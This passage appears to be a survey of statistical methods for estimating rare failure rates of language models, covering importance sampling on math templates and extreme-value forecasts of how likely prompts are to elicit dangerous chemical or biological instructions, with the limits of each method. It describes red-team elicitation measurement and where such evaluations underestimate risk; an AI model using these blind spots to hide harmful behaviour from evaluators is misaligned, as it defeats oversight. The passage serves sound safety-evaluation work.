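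Kim and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on nine templates. They compared how many problems importance sampling and ordinary sampling needed for equally narrow 99 percent intervals. Importance sampling needed 156 times fewer problems for Gemini on a problem about harvesting fruit. The reduction was no more than about 17 times for any other pair of model and template, and a few pairs showed almost none. Reductions were largest where failures were rare and concentrated.

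An evaluator should expect smaller savings in practice. Kim and colleagues report the best combination of sample sizes for each pair, among those whose intervals had close to the right coverage. Checking coverage required a reference value from a billion simulated draws. They also count problems rather than model runs, although a majority vote of 16 takes 16 runs per problem.

The method can distinguish between systems that both look almost perfect. On a problem about fish, with 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254 percent of the time and Qwen 0.0614 percent, with margins of error below 0.002 points. That doesn't make gpt-oss-20b more reliable in general, because it failed 0.16 percent of the time on a problem about placing objects on trays, where Qwen had no observed failures.

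The method needs inputs with adjustable parts and known probabilities, which templates have and ordinary user requests mostly do not. It also needs failures to learn from, so Kim and colleagues left out of the comparison the 9 of 27 pairs where they found none. For those pairs, they give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.00053 percent, based on a million draws. But the draws reuse stored answers to about 100,000 problems per template, so they are weaker evidence than a million independent tests.

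The method can also miss a second group of failures after finding the first. Suppose a rare combination of values makes up 0.01 percent of problems and always causes a failure. A first round of 1,000 problems will miss it about 90 percent of the time. The method may then focus on other problems and draw this combination as little as one-tenth as often. A final sample of 10,000 problems would then also miss it about 90 percent of the time. When it does, the estimated failure rate will be too low by 0.01 percentage points, and the interval, which uses a normal approximation, will not reflect the error.

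### Forecasting from tested inputs to rarer ones

Some failures may be too rare to appear in any test of practical size. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compared two methods on small models, importance sampling and extrapolation from the models' internal scores. Importance sampling was more accurate, but both beat ordinary sampling.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the prompts that come closest to failing. A prompt that produces a safe answer today may produce a harmful one in one attempt out of 10,000. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p, and forecast the highest p in a large deployment from a small evaluation:

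1. Measure p for every prompt in the evaluation.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment.

The crucial assumption is that the line is straight. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maximums, shows that the highest values of many quantities follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that these scores follow the Gumbel pattern, in which the worst prompt's −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has a p of 0.01 percent and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1 percent, −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. The forecast is then about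 0.56 percent for the worst in 10,000 and 2.1 percent for the worst in 100,000.

They tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, with requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Most of the tests measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but is only a stand-in for useful instructions.

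The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. Their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72 percent and 1.7 figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. That is still too often for a 95 percent upper bound, which should be too low at most 5 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to chance, and that a small evaluation may not reach the part of the tail where the pattern holds. They also assume that users send the same kinds of prompts that are in the evaluation.

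*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which also forecasts the worst case with extreme-value theory, warns that safety training may not make such forecasts more reliable. If the training lowers every risk score by the same factor, the shape of the tail stays the same and the forecast may still be too low. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes checking how well the assumed tail fits and whether the result changes when the evaluator moves the point where the tail begins. The evaluator should choose these checks before seeing the data.

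*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the worst risk among unseen prompts. Its prompts are 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, with 30 percent used to fit the forecast and 70 percent to check it. If paraphrases of the same question can appear in both sets, this task is easier than forecasting for new questions.

A forecast can also fail because the evaluator ran each prompt too few times. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that n runs per problem can't determine the chance of at least one success in more than n runs, even with unlimited problems. Suppose the evaluator runs each prompt once and sees harmful answers 1 percent of the time. Every prompt may have a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, or 1 percent of prompts may always produce one. If users try each prompt 100 times, 63 percent of prompts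 will produce at least one harmful answer in the first case, but only 1 percent will in the second.

The fitted line also cannot account for a rare slice with no prompts in the evaluation, because the ten highest scores will all come from other slices.
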